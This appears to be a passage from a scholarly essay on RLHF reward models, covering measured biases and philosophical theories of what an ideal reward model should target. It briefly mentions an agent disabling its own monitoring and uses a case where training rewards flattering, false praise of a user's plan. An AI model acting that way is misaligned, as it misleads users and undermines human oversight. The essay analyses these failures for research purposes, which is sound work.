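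Christian and colleagues extended this to ten leading reward models and 54 prompts, half about the best thing and half about the worst. They used lists of words psychologists associate with agency (such as success and ability) or communion (such as love and friendship). For the best thing, the Llama-based models ranked agency words higher than the Gemma-based ones did, and the Gemma-based models ranked communion words higher. For the worst thing, the pattern reversed. On average, the ten highest-scoring tokens included five communion words and no agency words for Gemma, and 3.7 communion words and 2.3 agency words for Llama.

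These ten models differed in their training data as well as their base, so the stronger evidence comes from reward models that Christian and colleagues trained themselves. They trained a small Llama model and a small Gemma model on the same comparisons with the same settings. With 77,000 comparisons, the gap between the two narrowed over roughly the first third of training and then stopped narrowing. When they used between 13,000 and 106,000 comparisons from a different dataset, the gap shrank as the data grew and had mostly closed by about 100,000. But reward models built on Alibaba's Qwen, a third model family, still differed from both after 100,000 comparisons.

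The difference exists before any preference training for the reward model. The pretrained versions of Llama and Gemma already assign different probabilities to these words. Christian and colleagues express the difference as a reward by running the drift-penalty formula backwards. Any language model can be treated as the exact solution to training another one on the reward

implicit reward = β × log(probability under the second model / probability under the first) + a constant for each prompt

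Very rare tokens can distort this ratio, so each token is weighted by its average probability under the two models. In all 21 pairings of Gemma 2 and Llama 3 models, the reward that would turn Gemma into Llama is higher for "Freedom" than for "Love". The gap generally grows with model size.

One-word answers are a narrow test, and preferring a word does not show that a reward model prefers a kind of advice. The training runs also used models with only two to three billion parameters and adjusted a small set of added parameters instead of the whole network. Training the whole network might erase more of what the reward model inherits.

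Reward models' political leanings seem to come partly from something other than annotators' politics. Fulay, Brannon and colleagues (2024), in *On the Relationship between Truth and Political Bias in Language Models*, used three open reward models to score 13,855 pairs of left-leaning and right-leaning statements on matched topics. All three scored the left-leaning statements higher on average. They then trained new reward models to tell true statements from false ones, using four datasets of facts about science, everyday life and other subjects, and removed the few political items they found. They trained models of three sizes on each dataset, and left-leaning statements again scored higher in 11 of the 12 cases. On taxation, however, both kinds of reward model scored right-leaning statements higher.

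Annotators' political tastes probably don't explain a lean that appears after training on science questions. The pretrained model may associate truth with one side's statements. The lean could also come from the test, because GPT-3.5 wrote the political statements and may have made one side sound more plausible. Fulay and colleagues found little sign that simple wording patterns caused the lean, except in one dataset that language models had written, and they do not settle on a cause.

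### Comparing reward models with groups of people

The most direct attempt to find out whose opinions reward models match is Elle (2025), in *Reward Model Perspectives*. Elle tested seven open reward models on two sources of human answers. One was PRISM, and the other was OpinionQA, a collection of 493 questions from Pew polls with answers from 60 demographic groups. Each reward model scored every answer to a question, and a formula called the softmax converted the scores into shares:

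share of answer c = exp(r_c) / (sum of exp(r) over all the answers)

With two answers, this is the Bradley–Terry formula. Elle then compared the shares with the proportion of each group that gave each answer:

alignment = average over questions of (1 − distance / largest possible distance)

An alignment of 1 means the two distributions are identical. For OpinionQA, whose answers run along a scale, the distance measures how far the shares of answers would have to move along that scale to turn one distribution into the other. For PRISM, the distance ignores the order of the answers.

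Alignment with PRISM's respondents as a whole ranged from 0.732 for Beaver, the reward model from the Safe RLHF project, to 0.930 for a model from the volunteer project OpenAssistant. The choice of reward model affected alignment more than the choice of group, but different reward models put the groups in a similar order. On OpinionQA, the average rank correlation between two reward models was 0.67, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation. It was highest for groups defined by income (0.91), party (0.83) and age (0.80), and much lower for ethnicity (0.30) and citizenship (0.05). On PRISM, it ranged from 0.08 to 0.66 depending on the attribute.

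The reward models most closely matched the preferences of people from the American South and people with less formal education. People with incomes below $30,000 also ranked high for agreement with the models, while some religious groups and people with more extreme political views ranked low.

Elle tried to make reward models match a target group more closely by adding text to the prompt. The text described a person from the group, told the reward model to answer as a member of the group, or asked a survey question about group membership and supplied the answer. The effects were small (0.06 to 0.15 on a scale with a maximum of 1), and in most cases the reward model matched the group better without the added text. At least with these models, developers evidently can't correct a reward model's leaning just by telling it whom to represent.

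### How far to trust the match

Elle ran the models between March and November 2024, and all of them are now old. They had learned from comparisons of chatbot replies, but the test had them score a survey question followed by a list of options and a bare answer such as "A very good thing". PRISM has only one annotator per prompt, so it can't show how a group divides on the same question, and its figures are hard to interpret. Elle also reports the same test statistic, 295.7, for two different tests, one on each dataset, so at least one of these figures needs checking.

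The softmax is a deeper problem because these reward models were not trained to make the shares match a population's answers, and the gaps between their scores depend partly on training choices. Suppose 40%, 30%, 20% and 10% of a group choose the first, second, third and fourth points on a scale. A reward model that gives all four answers the same score has an alignment of 0.83, while one that puts almost all its weight on the group's most popular answer has an alignment of only 0.67. A reward model can therefore have a high alignment because its scores barely distinguish the answers.

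This could also affect the ordering of groups. A reward model that scores all four answers equally would have a similarity of 0.95 to a group whose answers split 30, 25, 25 and 20 percent, but only 0.64 to one whose answers split 70, 20, 7 and 3 percent. People with extreme political views presumably agree with each other more than members of most groups do, which would fit their low rank. Several reward models with fairly flat scores could then rank the groups similarly without learning anybody's opinions. A baseline that scores every answer equally would show how much of the 0.67 comes from this effect.

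The result also fits poorly with earlier work on language models. OpinionQA comes from *Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?* (2023), by Shibani Santurkar and colleagues. As Fulay and colleagues summarise it, pretrained models leaned right and moved left after fine-tuning. If reward models helped cause that shift, we might expect them to match left-leaning groups best, and the lean that Fulay and colleagues measured was also to the left. Southerners and people with less formal education don't obviously fit this pattern.

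The findings may differ because they concern different systems. Fine-tuned language models reflect written demonstrations and their makers' own data in addition to any reward model, whereas Elle tested open reward models trained on public data. The findings may also differ because Elle's measure compares whole distributions, while training pushes a policy towards the highest-scoring answers. A reward model with flat scores could be closest to one group overall and still rank another group's favourite answer first. Region and education are also poor proxies for ideology, since people in the South disagree about politics too.

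### Biases that cancel out

An average can also hide leanings in opposite directions. Ghazaryan and Dönmez (2026), in *Better Reward Models Are Not Always Less Biased*, tested 16 dedicated reward models and 11 policies trained by direct preference optimization, which define a reward implicitly. They studied five of the reward models in depth. One of their tests used StereoSet, a dataset that pairs a sentence confirming a stereotype with one contradicting it.

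Across all 2,123 pairs, the reward model Skywork-8B scored the sentence that contradicted the stereotype higher 49% of the time, almost exactly what a coin toss would give. Converting the reported log-odds into percentages for each type of stereotype gives a different picture:

| Type of stereotype | Pairs | Contradicting sentence scored higher |
|---|---|---|
| Gender | 242 | 36% |
| Profession | 827 | 42% |
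| Race | 976 | 57% |
| Religion | 78 | 60% |

The figure for religion is uncertain because it rests on few pairs. Of the 16 dedicated reward models, 12 significantly favoured gender stereotypes and 12 favoured occupational ones, while none significantly favoured the opposite in either case. On race, seven favoured stereotypes and seven favoured the opposite.

Different tests of the same bias can also give conflicting results. ArmoRM showed almost no gender bias on WinoGender, a test that changes only the pronoun in a sentence, but favoured the stereotype in 67% of StereoSet's gender pairs. Results also depend on the prompt's wording. InternLM2-7B scored the sentence that contradicted the stereotype higher 59% of the time, but only 45% of the time once the prompt explicitly asked for a continuation. Under the original wording, it also scored an irrelevant sentence above a coherent stereotyped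 one in 56% of pairs, so its apparent avoidance of stereotypes came with weaker sensitivity to context.

Ghazaryan and Dönmez found that a reward model's base model family was a better predictor of how well it avoided racial and religious stereotypes than its rank on a standard accuracy benchmark. This is consistent with reward models inheriting the tendency from pretraining, but models in one family often also share preference data, which could explain the result too. Elle had also found that stereotypes varied between reward models. When a question didn't give enough information for an answer, the Beaver reward model never scored "unknown" highest, while a small OpenAssistant model tended to favour it.

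### What a demographic label can tell

Suppose two groups are the same size, and 60% of one and 40% of the other prefer response A to response B. Two people from different groups disagree 52% of the time, but two people from the same group disagree almost as often, 48% of the time. Group membership accounts for only 4% of the variance in choices. Someone who guessed each person's choice from their group would be right 60% of the time, compared with 50% for a coin toss.

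The label can still be useful, because a reward model trained only on the first group would rank A first and one trained only on the second would rank B first. A developer has good reason to want to know this if the second group has much more at stake, as low-income students do in the Pell Grant example. But the developer can't tell from the label what a particular person wants or why the groups differ. The difference could come from their values, their circumstances or the prompts they happened to see.

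People's preferences also vary widely within countries. Zhang and colleagues surveyed nationally representative samples, giving each participant 20 of the 60 prompts. For each prompt, participants chose among a language model's default response and three curated ones, two expressing opposite values and one balanced. On a scale from fully traditional to fully secular, most people in every country were near the middle, but substantial numbers leaned each way. The same was true on the scale from survival to self-expression.

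Some of that spread must be noise, because only about 14 of each participant's 20 prompts concerned these two dimensions. If each person's score on a dimension came from seven random choices among the three curated responses, the scores would still have a standard deviation of about 0.15.

To separate lasting differences in preferences from noise, researchers need many choices from each person and several people judging the same prompt. Community Alignment provides both, with a median of 67 comparisons per annotator and at least ten annotators on each of 2,582 prompts. Balancing such a dataset by age, gender and ethnicity gives each group its share of the labels. But the 40% of the first group who prefer B would still be outvoted within it, and a developer could find them only by looking at individual choices.

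## Defining the ideal reward model by what people prefer

Even if the developer looks at individual choices and finds the outvoted 40%, it is still unclear whether the reward model makes a mistake when it scores A above B for them. That depends on the reward model's target, meaning what its scores are supposed to match, which is not yet settled. A score is a mistake only if it departs from that target.

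A reward model's task, unlike a thermostat's, doesn't define its target, so developers can judge the model only against the human judgements it learned from. They can check that its scores reproduce those judgements, but they can't use the judgements to tell whether annotators were right to prefer one response over another. In practice, developers mostly work without settling that question. Lambert describes RLHF as an effort to maximise performance on particular skills, not to measure how closely a model matches particular values.

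### Is reward modelling neutral about ethics?

*Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (Leike, Krueger and colleagues, 2018) set out reward modelling as a research programme. In it, the reward model learns what to achieve and the policy learns how to achieve it. The paper uses the term "preference payload" for the questions of whose preferences count and how to trade them off. It leaves these questions out, "despite their obvious importance", and claims that its approach is agnostic about ethics provided developers can supply enough feedback.

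The claim is true in one sense. The training loss doesn't refer to any moral theory or legal system, and the same code will run whatever values the labelers hold. The paper also considers one agent serving one user, so there are no conflicting preferences between people to aggregate.

But how much feedback is enough depends on the target. Siththaranjan and colleagues proved that no number of comparisons is enough if the target is average utility. If the target is what users would want after learning the facts, even a million judgements from people who haven't learned them may be the wrong data. A developer therefore needs a target before they can say whether the condition in Leike's claim holds.

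Leike and colleagues also give a short proof that a correct reward function exists. Let H be the set of all courses of behaviour that count as aligned. If H is not empty, and the agent receives reward only while its behaviour belongs to H, then every optimal policy stays within H. The proof is valid, but it takes H as given. Someone who thinks an assistant should always mention the Pell Grant has a different H from someone who thinks it should follow the majority of its customers, so the correct reward function is different for each of them. Leike and colleagues had in mind failures that almost everyone would exclude from H, such as an agent disabling its own monitoring, and taking H as given is much safer in those cases.

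Gabriel (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment*, uses the term "simple thesis" for the idea that engineers can solve the technical problem first and load in any values later. He doubts it because training methods may favour some values over others. Reinforcement learning maximises a total, which suits theories such as utilitarianism, where the right action also maximises something. It suits rights less well, since a right is a claim that a person keeps even when everyone else would gain by overriding it. The limit on average harm discussed earlier has the same weakness, because the average can stay within the limit while a few people are seriously harmed.

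*Alignment of Language Agents* (2021) gives a practical reason for the same doubt. The data needed for different targets vary in cost and reliability, which affects which methods can work. A later review, *Understanding the Process of Human-AI Value Alignment* (2025), argues that separating the technical problem from the ethical one keeps a paper to a manageable size but obscures how the two interact.

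Gabriel points out that learning from people instead of from written principles still requires someone to decide which people to learn from, and whether to leave out those who are plainly unethical.

### Three test cases

The proposals below all define the target by what people prefer, but they differ on which preferences matter. Three cases show the differences. The Pell Grant case comes from Siththaranjan and colleagues and uses the same illustrative utilities as earlier, and the other two are invented.

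| Case | The two replies | What people choose |
|---|---|---|
| Pell Grant | One leaves out the aid programme, the other describes it | 80% prefer to leave it out, but the other 20% have far more at stake |
| Assisted dying | One concludes that assisted dying is wrong, the other that it is permissible | 50% prefer each |
| Café plan | One praises a user's business plan, the other points out that it omits the rent, so the café would lose money | 70% prefer the praise |

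### Predicting what a population would choose

The least ambitious target for a reward model is to predict people's judgements. To define this target exactly, a developer has to specify a population, the question they are asked, the conditions under which they answer, and the pairs of replies they compare. The target for each pair is the share of the population who would choose the first reply. A reward model is ideal if its scores predict these shares with the lowest average loss that any scores could achieve, using the standard loss function. Even an ideal model will mispredict some pairs, because no scores can reproduce a Condorcet cycle, so only a model's loss above that minimum counts as error.

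The argument for this prediction target runs as follows:

1. A target is useful only if somebody can find out when a reward model has missed it.
2. People can report which reply they prefer, whereas nobody can directly measure how good a reply is.
3. A developer who departs from the reported preferences puts their own values in place of other people's.
4. So the scores should match the reported preferences.

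The first two premises are strong. If 1,000 people drawn at random from the population compare two replies, the share who prefer a given reply will usually be within about three percentage points of the share in the whole population. Gabriel likewise sees advantages in learning from people's behaviour, because the data are accessible and economists have studied the approach thoroughly.

By this standard, the reward model in the Pell Grant case makes no error when it scores the reply without the information higher. In the café case it should score the praise 0.85 higher, and with β at 0.1 the exact solution multiplies the policy's odds of praising the plan by nearly 4,800. The two replies about assisted dying should tie, but a tie doesn't make the policy neutral, because it leaves the odds between the replies unchanged. If the starting model condemned assisted dying nine times out of ten,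 the trained policy will do so too.

The oldest objection comes from David Hume, who complained in his *Treatise of Human Nature* that moralists move from claims about what is to claims about what ought to be without explaining the step. If 70% of annotators prefer the praise, that is a fact about annotators. We can conclude that the assistant ought to praise the plan only if we add another premise, such as "an assistant ought to give people what most of them choose", and collecting more comparisons would not support that premise. Lambert and colleagues connect this gap to Sen's distinction between choice and preference, since an annotator's click may not show which reply they think is better.

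Gabriel gives three reasons to doubt that extra premise. First, people prefer things that harm them, sometimes because they don't know the consequences, as with the café plan, and sometimes because of addiction or impatience. Second, people have preferences about how others should live, some of them malicious. Third, people adapt their preferences to their circumstances. He quotes Sen's remark that someone who has had few opportunities may be more easily reconciled to deprivation than someone raised in comfort. For example, a low-income student who has always assumed that college is for other people might skip the paragraph on the Pell Grant. Under the prediction target, skipping it would count as one more vote against including it.

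A defender could answer that the target is only meant to describe what people prefer, and that an opinion poll can be accurate even when the public is wrong. This works for a reward model that somebody only consults, but developers train policies to produce whatever scores highest. They therefore have to defend the choice to follow people's preferences, as well as the accuracy of the measurement. A poll's organisers would likewise have to defend majority rule, as well as their sampling, if its result automatically became law.

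A developer can get better verdicts while keeping this definition. They could ask annotators which reply is more accurate, or give them time to check the sums, and the majority in the café case might well switch. The developer could also name low-income students as the population, which would reverse the Pell Grant verdict. But this undermines the third premise. If the verdict depends on which population and question the developer picks, following reported preferences doesn't keep the developer's values out.

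### Maximising welfare

A second proposal scores each reply by how good it is for the people it affects. If u_i(A) is person i's utility when the assistant gives reply A, and there are n people, the target is

W(A) = (u_1(A) + u_2(A) + … + u_n(A)) / n

A reward model is ideal if its scores equal W, apart from the choice of a zero point and a unit.

To justify adding utilities up, economists often turn to a theorem that John Harsanyi published in *Cardinal Welfare, Individualistic Ethics, and Interpersonal Comparisons of Utility* (1955). In the version given by Greaves, in *A reconsideration of the Harsanyi-Sen-Weymark debate on utilitarianism*, it concerns a fixed group of people and a set of gambles over outcomes, and it has three conditions:

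- For each person, the ranking of gambles by how good they are for that person satisfies the von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms.
- The ranking of gambles by how good they are overall satisfies the same axioms.
- If one gamble is at least as good as another for everybody, it is at least as good overall. If it is also better for somebody, it is better overall. Economists call this the Pareto condition.

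It follows that the overall value of a gamble is a weighted sum of everybody's expected utilities, with positive weights.

If two gambles give each person the same expected utility, they are equally good for everyone, so by the Pareto condition they are equally good overall. Overall value therefore depends only on the list of individual expected utilities. If a fair coin decides between two gambles, the axioms imply that each person's expected utility is halfway between their expected utilities from the two gambles, and that the overall value is halfway between the two overall values. With a biased coin, these midpoints become averages weighted by the coin's probabilities. Only a weighted sum of individual utilities, plus a constant, satisfies this condition for every possible mixture.

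Reinforcement learning already satisfies the second condition because, leaving aside the drift penalty, it ranks policies by their average reward, and every ranking by an average satisfies the axioms. If each person's ranking also satisfies the axioms, and the developer wants the reward to satisfy the Pareto condition, the reward has to be a weighted sum of people's utilities.

An ordinary reward model can fail this test. Suppose the assisted-dying case has a third, evasive reply, and each person values the reply they agree with at 10, the evasive one at 4 and the opposing one at 0. As with the cautious answer earlier, people split evenly on every pair, so all three replies get the same score. But a policy that gave each firm reply half the time would be worth 5 to everyone, while one that always gave the evasive reply would be worth 4. The two policies therefore have the same average reward,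 even though everyone is better off with the first.

The theorem doesn't specify the weights, so Weymark (1991), in *A reconsideration of the Harsanyi–Sen debate on utilitarianism*, calls the resulting rules "weighted utilitarian". In the Pell Grant case, the reply without the information is better overall only if a unit of a low-income student's utility counts less than 40% as much as a unit of a high-income student's. To get equal weights, Harsanyi added a second argument. He asked which option a rational person would choose if they had an equal chance of being anyone in the society. John Rawls later used a similar thought experiment but thought such a person would pick the option with the best outcome for the worst off. Harsanyi's and Rawls's approaches agree in the Pell Grant case, since the information raises both the average utility and the lowest one.

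In the café case, the welfare target includes what happens after the user's first reaction. If the praise is worth 2 to the user and the warning would save them 50, the warning is better. If the user is only daydreaming and will never open a café, the praise is better, even though it is false. Annotators' choices are weak evidence either way, since their own savings aren't at risk. In the assisted-dying case, with only the two original replies, the verdict depends on which side cares more and on how the replies affect people. Whether assisted dying is actually wrong matters only through those effects.

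### Objections to the welfare target

Each of Harsanyi's conditions has critics. The Pareto condition looks the most secure, but it depends on what "good for somebody" means. Harsanyi took the rankings to be people's preferences. If every user wrongly believes that the café will make money, they may all prefer the praise, and the condition then requires the assistant to give it. Greaves cites a similar objection by Philippe Mongin and Claude d'Aspremont, who hold that people have the final say on their own tastes but that their factual beliefs deserve less deference. Greaves instead takes the rankings to describe what is actually better for each person. This avoids the problem but weakens the link to the data, because annotators' comparisons no longer directly measure the quantities in the sum.

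The economist Peter Diamond objected in 1967 to applying the axioms to overall goodness. Suppose only one kidney is available for two equally ill patients. On Harsanyi's view, giving it to the first patient is as good as tossing a coin, since the total is the same, but many people think the toss is fairer. Likewise, if both sides in the assisted-dying case have the same at stake, W scores a policy that always sides with one of them the same as a policy that alternates.

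Comparing one person's utility with another's also remains a problem, because the theorem gives no reason to prefer any particular set of positive weights.

Amartya Sen and Weymark raised a different doubt, which arises even for one person. Von Neumann–Morgenstern utility measures how people rank gambles, and it might not measure how well their lives go. Suppose we could score happiness, and a cautious person was indifferent between 25 units for certain and an even chance of 0 or 100. Their utility then behaves like the square root of their happiness, since the square root of 25 is 5, which is halfway between the square roots of 0 and 100. Now suppose one policy gives two such people 36 units of happiness each, and another gives 100 to one and nothing to the other. Total happiness is higher under the unequal policy (100 against 72), but total utility is higher under the equal one (12 against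 10). Harsanyi's theorem supports adding up utility, but Sen and Weymark argue that utilitarians wanted to add up well-being.

Greaves calls this dispute "a semantic storm in a teacup". In her view, the word "well-being" had no exact unit before decision theory supplied one, so there was no independent quantity for Harsanyi to have confused with utility. The example gives her view some support. Suppose a coin toss decides which of the two people gets the 100. Each would prefer a certain 36, with a utility of 6, to the toss, with an expected utility of 5. A developer who maximised total happiness would choose the toss against the wishes of both. But even if Greaves is right, developers still have to choose a scale, and their choice changes which policy ranks best.

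Probably the most famous objection to utilitarianism is Rawls's 1971 objection that it ignores the separateness of persons. It makes sense for someone to put up with an hour at the dentist to avoid a month of toothache, because the same person gets the benefit. Adding up utilities treats a loss to one person and a larger gain to somebody else in the same way, although the person who loses gets nothing back. The assistant that mocks a religious minority for the intense pleasure of 1% of its users harms the minority for other people's benefit in this way. Gabriel gives the example of punishing an innocent scapegoat to prevent violence, which he thinks could be wrong even if it served a society's collective interest.

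Harsanyi's supporters can ask which of his conditions the objection is supposed to refute. *Harsanyi Utilitarian Theorems without Tears* reports that Harsanyi even called his Pareto condition the "individualism postulate". But the Pareto condition only covers cases in which nobody loses. The axioms for the overall ranking extend the result to cases in which some people lose and others gain, so a critic who takes separateness seriously has a natural reason to reject one of those axioms.

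A compromise would give more weight to gains for badly off people. Unless this only adjusts the scale, it also conflicts with the theorem. Applying the extra weight to people's expected utilities violates the axioms for the overall ranking, and applying it to the final outcomes violates the Pareto condition. Another option is to maximise welfare only within limits set by rights. That seems to fit many people's moral views better, but somebody then has to specify the rights, and people's preferences alone no longer define the target.

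### What people would want if they knew more

The definition could instead use what people would prefer if they were better informed. In the café case, most people who preferred the praise would presumably change their minds if they noticed the missing rent. Philosophers have developed this idea into what are often called ideal-adviser theories, and Peter Railton gave an influential version in 1986. In his example, a traveller named Lonnie feels ill in a foreign country and craves milk, not realising that he is dehydrated and that milk would make him feel worse. A fully informed Lonnie would want the actual Lonnie to have clear liquids instead, and Railton holds that this is what is good for him.

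To turn this into a target, we can imagine an adviser for each person, who is that same person with full and vivid knowledge of the relevant facts and no errors of reasoning. Reply A is better for the person than reply B if the adviser would want the actual person to receive A rather than B. The adviser must choose on the actual person's behalf because someone who already knew about the rent would learn nothing from the warning and might prefer the praise, but would want their uninformed self to hear the warning. A reward model is ideal if its ranking of replies matches the one that some aggregation rule produces from the advisers' rankings.

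The argument is that people usually want a reply for a purpose, such as opening a café that survives, and a false belief can make them choose a reply that defeats it. When they learn the truth and their preference changes, they generally regard the change as a correction, not just a change of taste. So if preferences have any authority over what an assistant should do, corrected preferences have more. Relying on them also seems to avoid the charge that a developer is imposing values on people, because the correction starts from their own aims.

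In the café case, the warning comes out ahead, as we would hope. The result in the Pell Grant case is less satisfying. High-income students correctly see that the information is no use to them, so if their advisers consider only what is good for them, the split stays at 80–20. An aggregation rule that only counts how many people prefer each option would still leave the information out. To get a different result, either the rule has to consider how much is at stake, which brings back the problem of comparing utilities, or the advisers have to care about other students.

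Some theories do expect advisers to care. In *The Moral Problem* (1994), Michael Smith argued that what people have reason to do depends on what they would want if they were fully rational. To be fully rational, they would need true beliefs and would also have to revise their desires until those desires formed a coherent and justifiable whole. Smith thought that everyone who did this would arrive at the same desires about what to do in any given situation.

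Gabriel is more doubtful. He accepts that correcting for ignorance and poor reasoning would remove many errors, but points out that a developer would have to filter people's actual preferences, and so could no longer find the target by observation alone. The filter also would not remove harmful aims. Hume held that someone could be fully informed and reason well but still have any aim at all, including hurting themselves or others. Kant, Derek Parfit and others replied that aims themselves can be irrational, such as devoting one's life to counting blades of grass. Gabriel notes that philosophers who accept this still disagree about which aims reason requires.

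### Is the adviser still the same person?

David Sobel and Connie Rosati attacked the idea of the fully informed adviser itself in the mid-1990s. Sobel's 1994 paper starts from the fact that some knowledge comes only from experience. To judge whether a grieving user would be better off with a religious reply or a secular one, an adviser might need to know what both lifelong faith and never having had any faith are like. Nobody can experience both first-hand. An adviser who lived the two lives in turn would either remember the first, which would affect how they experienced the second, or forget each life before starting the next and be unable to compare the two. Sobel also worried that an adviser with such vast experience might see an ordinary human life the way we see life after severe brain damage, and conclude that the actual person would be better off dead.

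Rosati (1995) asked why the actual person should listen to a fully informed version of themselves. Learning everything about every possible life would change someone's character and concerns, and different people would need different traits even to appreciate the same facts. The resulting adviser might share the person's history but little else. In that case the adviser's wishes would resemble a stranger's, and the theory would no longer start from the person's own point of view.

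These objections are strongest against advisers who know everything. A developer could settle for a much smaller correction, in which people learn only the facts relevant to their choice. The café owner needs to know only about one missing line in a budget, and would remain recognisably the same person after learning of it. The grieving user's case is harder to handle this way, as is any question about what kind of life to lead. A target based on this smaller correction therefore handles false answers well but gives much less guidance on conflicts of values.

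### Coherent extrapolated volition

In 2004, Eliezer Yudkowsky proposed coherent extrapolated volition as the goal for a future superintelligent AI. The AI would work out what humanity as a whole would wish for if people had more knowledge, could think more quickly, were closer to the kind of people they want to be, and had developed further together. The third condition gives weight to people's preferences about their own preferences, such as an annotator's wish to enjoy flattery less.

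Under Yudkowsky's proposal, the AI would act on people's extrapolated wishes only where they agree, whereas the aggregation rules discussed so far average out disagreement. He also wanted it to be easier to block a shared wish than to establish one. If well-off students who knew more would wish poorer students to hear about the Pell Grant, nothing would prevent the AI from including it. If people still disagreed about assisted dying after such reflection, the AI would have no common wish to act on.

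Unlike an AI that is deciding whether to intervene in the world, an assistant that has been asked a question doesn't really have the option of doing nothing. A refusal or an evasive answer is also a reply, which some people will like less than others do, and a reward model has to score it too. Coherent extrapolated volition provides no method for scoring it when people's extrapolated wishes conflict.

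### Would informed people agree, and who could check?

Smith's case for agreement draws on how people argue. Two people who dispute whether assisted dying is wrong behave as if good enough arguments would lead them both to the same answer. Some moral disputes, including the one over slavery, have also ended in wide agreement. But changes in power and upbringing can produce agreement too, so it is hard to tell how much of it came from argument.

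Learning the facts can also change many people's minds without reducing overall disagreement. Suppose 50 out of 100 people oppose assisted dying and 50 support it. Twenty of the opponents object only because they believe families often put pressure on patients, and 20 of the supporters approve only because they believe pain relief often fails. If all 40 learn that these beliefs are false, they change sides and the split is still 50–50. The other 60 disagree for reasons that don't depend on these facts.

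Even if informed people would agree, a developer has no fully informed people to ask. Some researchers define an ideal annotator in a narrower sense. Dandekar, Deshmukh and colleagues study annotators' beliefs about the ability of the system in training in *A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF* (2025). Their example is a car that can take a short road along a cliff or a longer, safer one. An annotator who expects perfect driving will prefer the short road, and a car that learns from this preference but drives imperfectly may go over the edge. In an experiment with human participants, the researchers found that simple interventions could change people's beliefs about the system's abilities, and with them their preferences.

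Dandekar and colleagues define the ideal beliefs as those that lead annotators to give the labels that train the best possible policy. They measure "best" by a ground-truth reward function, which they assume exists. That assumption is reasonable for a car that has to reach its destination without falling off a cliff, but in the three test cases the correct reward is in dispute. They stress that the ideal is a theoretical reference point and don't propose to calculate it in practice.

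Developers could try to approximate informed judgement by giving annotators more time, evidence and help. Leike and colleagues suggest that agents trained with reward modelling could help people evaluate the next generation of agents on tasks too complex for people to judge alone. With such help, annotators might notice the missing rent. On assisted dying, however, an AI helper would have to select which facts and arguments to show, and the reward model used to train it would have influenced that selection. An annotator who changed their mind might have become better informed, or might only have moved closer to the answers that reward model scored highly.

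A developer can at least ask the same annotators again after they have learned more. If support for praising the café plan falls from 70% to 10% once they learn that the plan leaves out rent, the first figure mostly reflected a mistake. But if they are still split 50–50 on assisted dying after a week of reading, the developer can't tell whether another week would have changed the split.

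## Defining the ideal reward model by standards, procedures or results

A driving examiner grades candidates against published rules, so even a charming driver fails for ignoring a stop sign. A developer whose annotators are still split after a week of reading could likewise judge replies without making anyone's preferences the target. The scores could measure how well replies meet a standard, or match a ranking produced by a fair procedure. The developer could also count any scores as right if the policy trained on them behaves well.

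### Fidelity to a standard

A developer can define the ideal reward model by choosing a standard, which may be a written document or the norms of a role. The ideal model ranks the replies to each prompt by how well they comply with that standard. OpenAI's Model Spec, first published in 2024, and Anthropic's constitution for its Claude models are examples of such documents.

*Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) argues that RLHF already works this way, although its developers describe it as learning preferences. Annotators mostly answer questions such as how well a reply follows the user's instructions or whether it is harmful. The paper calls these answers "goodness-of-a-kind" judgements, because they concern how good something is as a helpful or harmless reply. These judgements don't show whether the annotator would like to receive the reply.

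If that is right, comparisons are evidence about a standard, and annotators can misread it. Suppose the instructions in the café case ask for the more accurate reply. Then the 70% who choose the praise are mistaken, and an ideal reward model scores the warning higher. Under the prediction target, their choices would instead define the correct score.

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues also describe a problem with preferences that better information can't solve. People sometimes change what they value, for instance by practising an art form until they appreciate it or by adopting a new way of life, and they need not be better informed before or after the change. An assistant that serves someone for many years can't simply aim at what that person prefers, because somebody has to decide whether the earlier or the later preferences count, whereas a standard for good assistance can stay the same while the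 person changes.

They propose a standard based on the assistant's role, which is a narrower basis than morality as a whole. In their account, a good assistant doesn't presume to know what a person wants. When a choice is hard, it helps the person make an informed decision and doesn't pretend to know which option is better. It respects the person's values, lets those values develop without manipulating them, and may refuse a request that would harm somebody else.

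These norms imply fairly clear answers in two of the three test cases. An assistant that doesn't assume it knows a student's circumstances should mention the Pell Grant, since a student who doesn't need the information loses very little. The assistant should also mention the rent to the café owner, who can't make an informed decision without knowing about it. The assisted dying case depends on whether the assistant should show the same restraint on moral questions as on hard personal choices. If it should, both replies break the norm by taking a side, so neither should score higher.

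### When clauses collide

A written standard has to become training data before it can affect a reward model. Constitutional AI, a method that Anthropic researchers published in 2022, uses a language model as a judge to produce this data. *Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback* (Conitzer, Freedman and colleagues, 2024) describes how the judge receives a prompt, some of the written principles, and two replies labelled A and B. The developers then train the reward model on the probability that the judge answers A or B. The reward model therefore learns one language model's interpretation of the principles.

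Suppose a constitution contains the clauses "be accurate" and "be encouraging". In the café case, a judge who applies the accuracy clause picks the warning, and a judge who applies the encouragement clause picks the praise. The constitution doesn't determine which to pick unless it also has a rule for conflicts between clauses.

If they ranked the clauses strictly, with accuracy first, the smallest gain in accuracy would outweigh any amount of kindness. Suppose a bereaved user asks whether calling the doctor earlier would have saved their father. Adding an exact survival rate would make the reply slightly more informative and much crueller, and the ranking would require it. Weighing the clauses against each other avoids this result, but then someone has to choose the weights, just as with separate scores for helpfulness and harmlessness.

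Leaving the weights unstated doesn't avoid the choice either. Suppose the constitution has four clauses: be accurate, be encouraging, be warm, and respect the user's ambitions. If the developer draws one clause at random for each comparison and the judge always follows it, the praise wins 75% of the time. If an editor merges the last three clauses into "be supportive", the praise wins only 50% of the time. The number of clauses about an idea sets its weight, much as near-copies of a response can affect a ranking of responses.

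Conitzer and colleagues suggest treating ethical principles as voters, each with its own ranking of the replies. This makes the rule for combining them explicit, but principles can then produce majority cycles, just as objectives and annotators can. Halpern and colleagues similarly think that Constitutional AI moves the aggregation problem up one level, because a constitution is itself made by combining principles, and somebody still has to use discretion when they conflict.

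People can accept the same clause and still disagree about what it means. Gabriel discusses a review by Anna Jobin and colleagues of 84 documents on AI ethics, which found convergence on five principles: transparency, justice and fairness, avoiding harm, responsibility, and privacy. But the documents differed substantially in how they interpreted these principles and whom they applied them to. For example, one person may take fairness to mean unbiased treatment, and another may take it to mean fair outcomes. In the Pell Grant case, the first might be satisfied if every student got the same reply without the information, while the second would object that low-income students lose far more from the omission.

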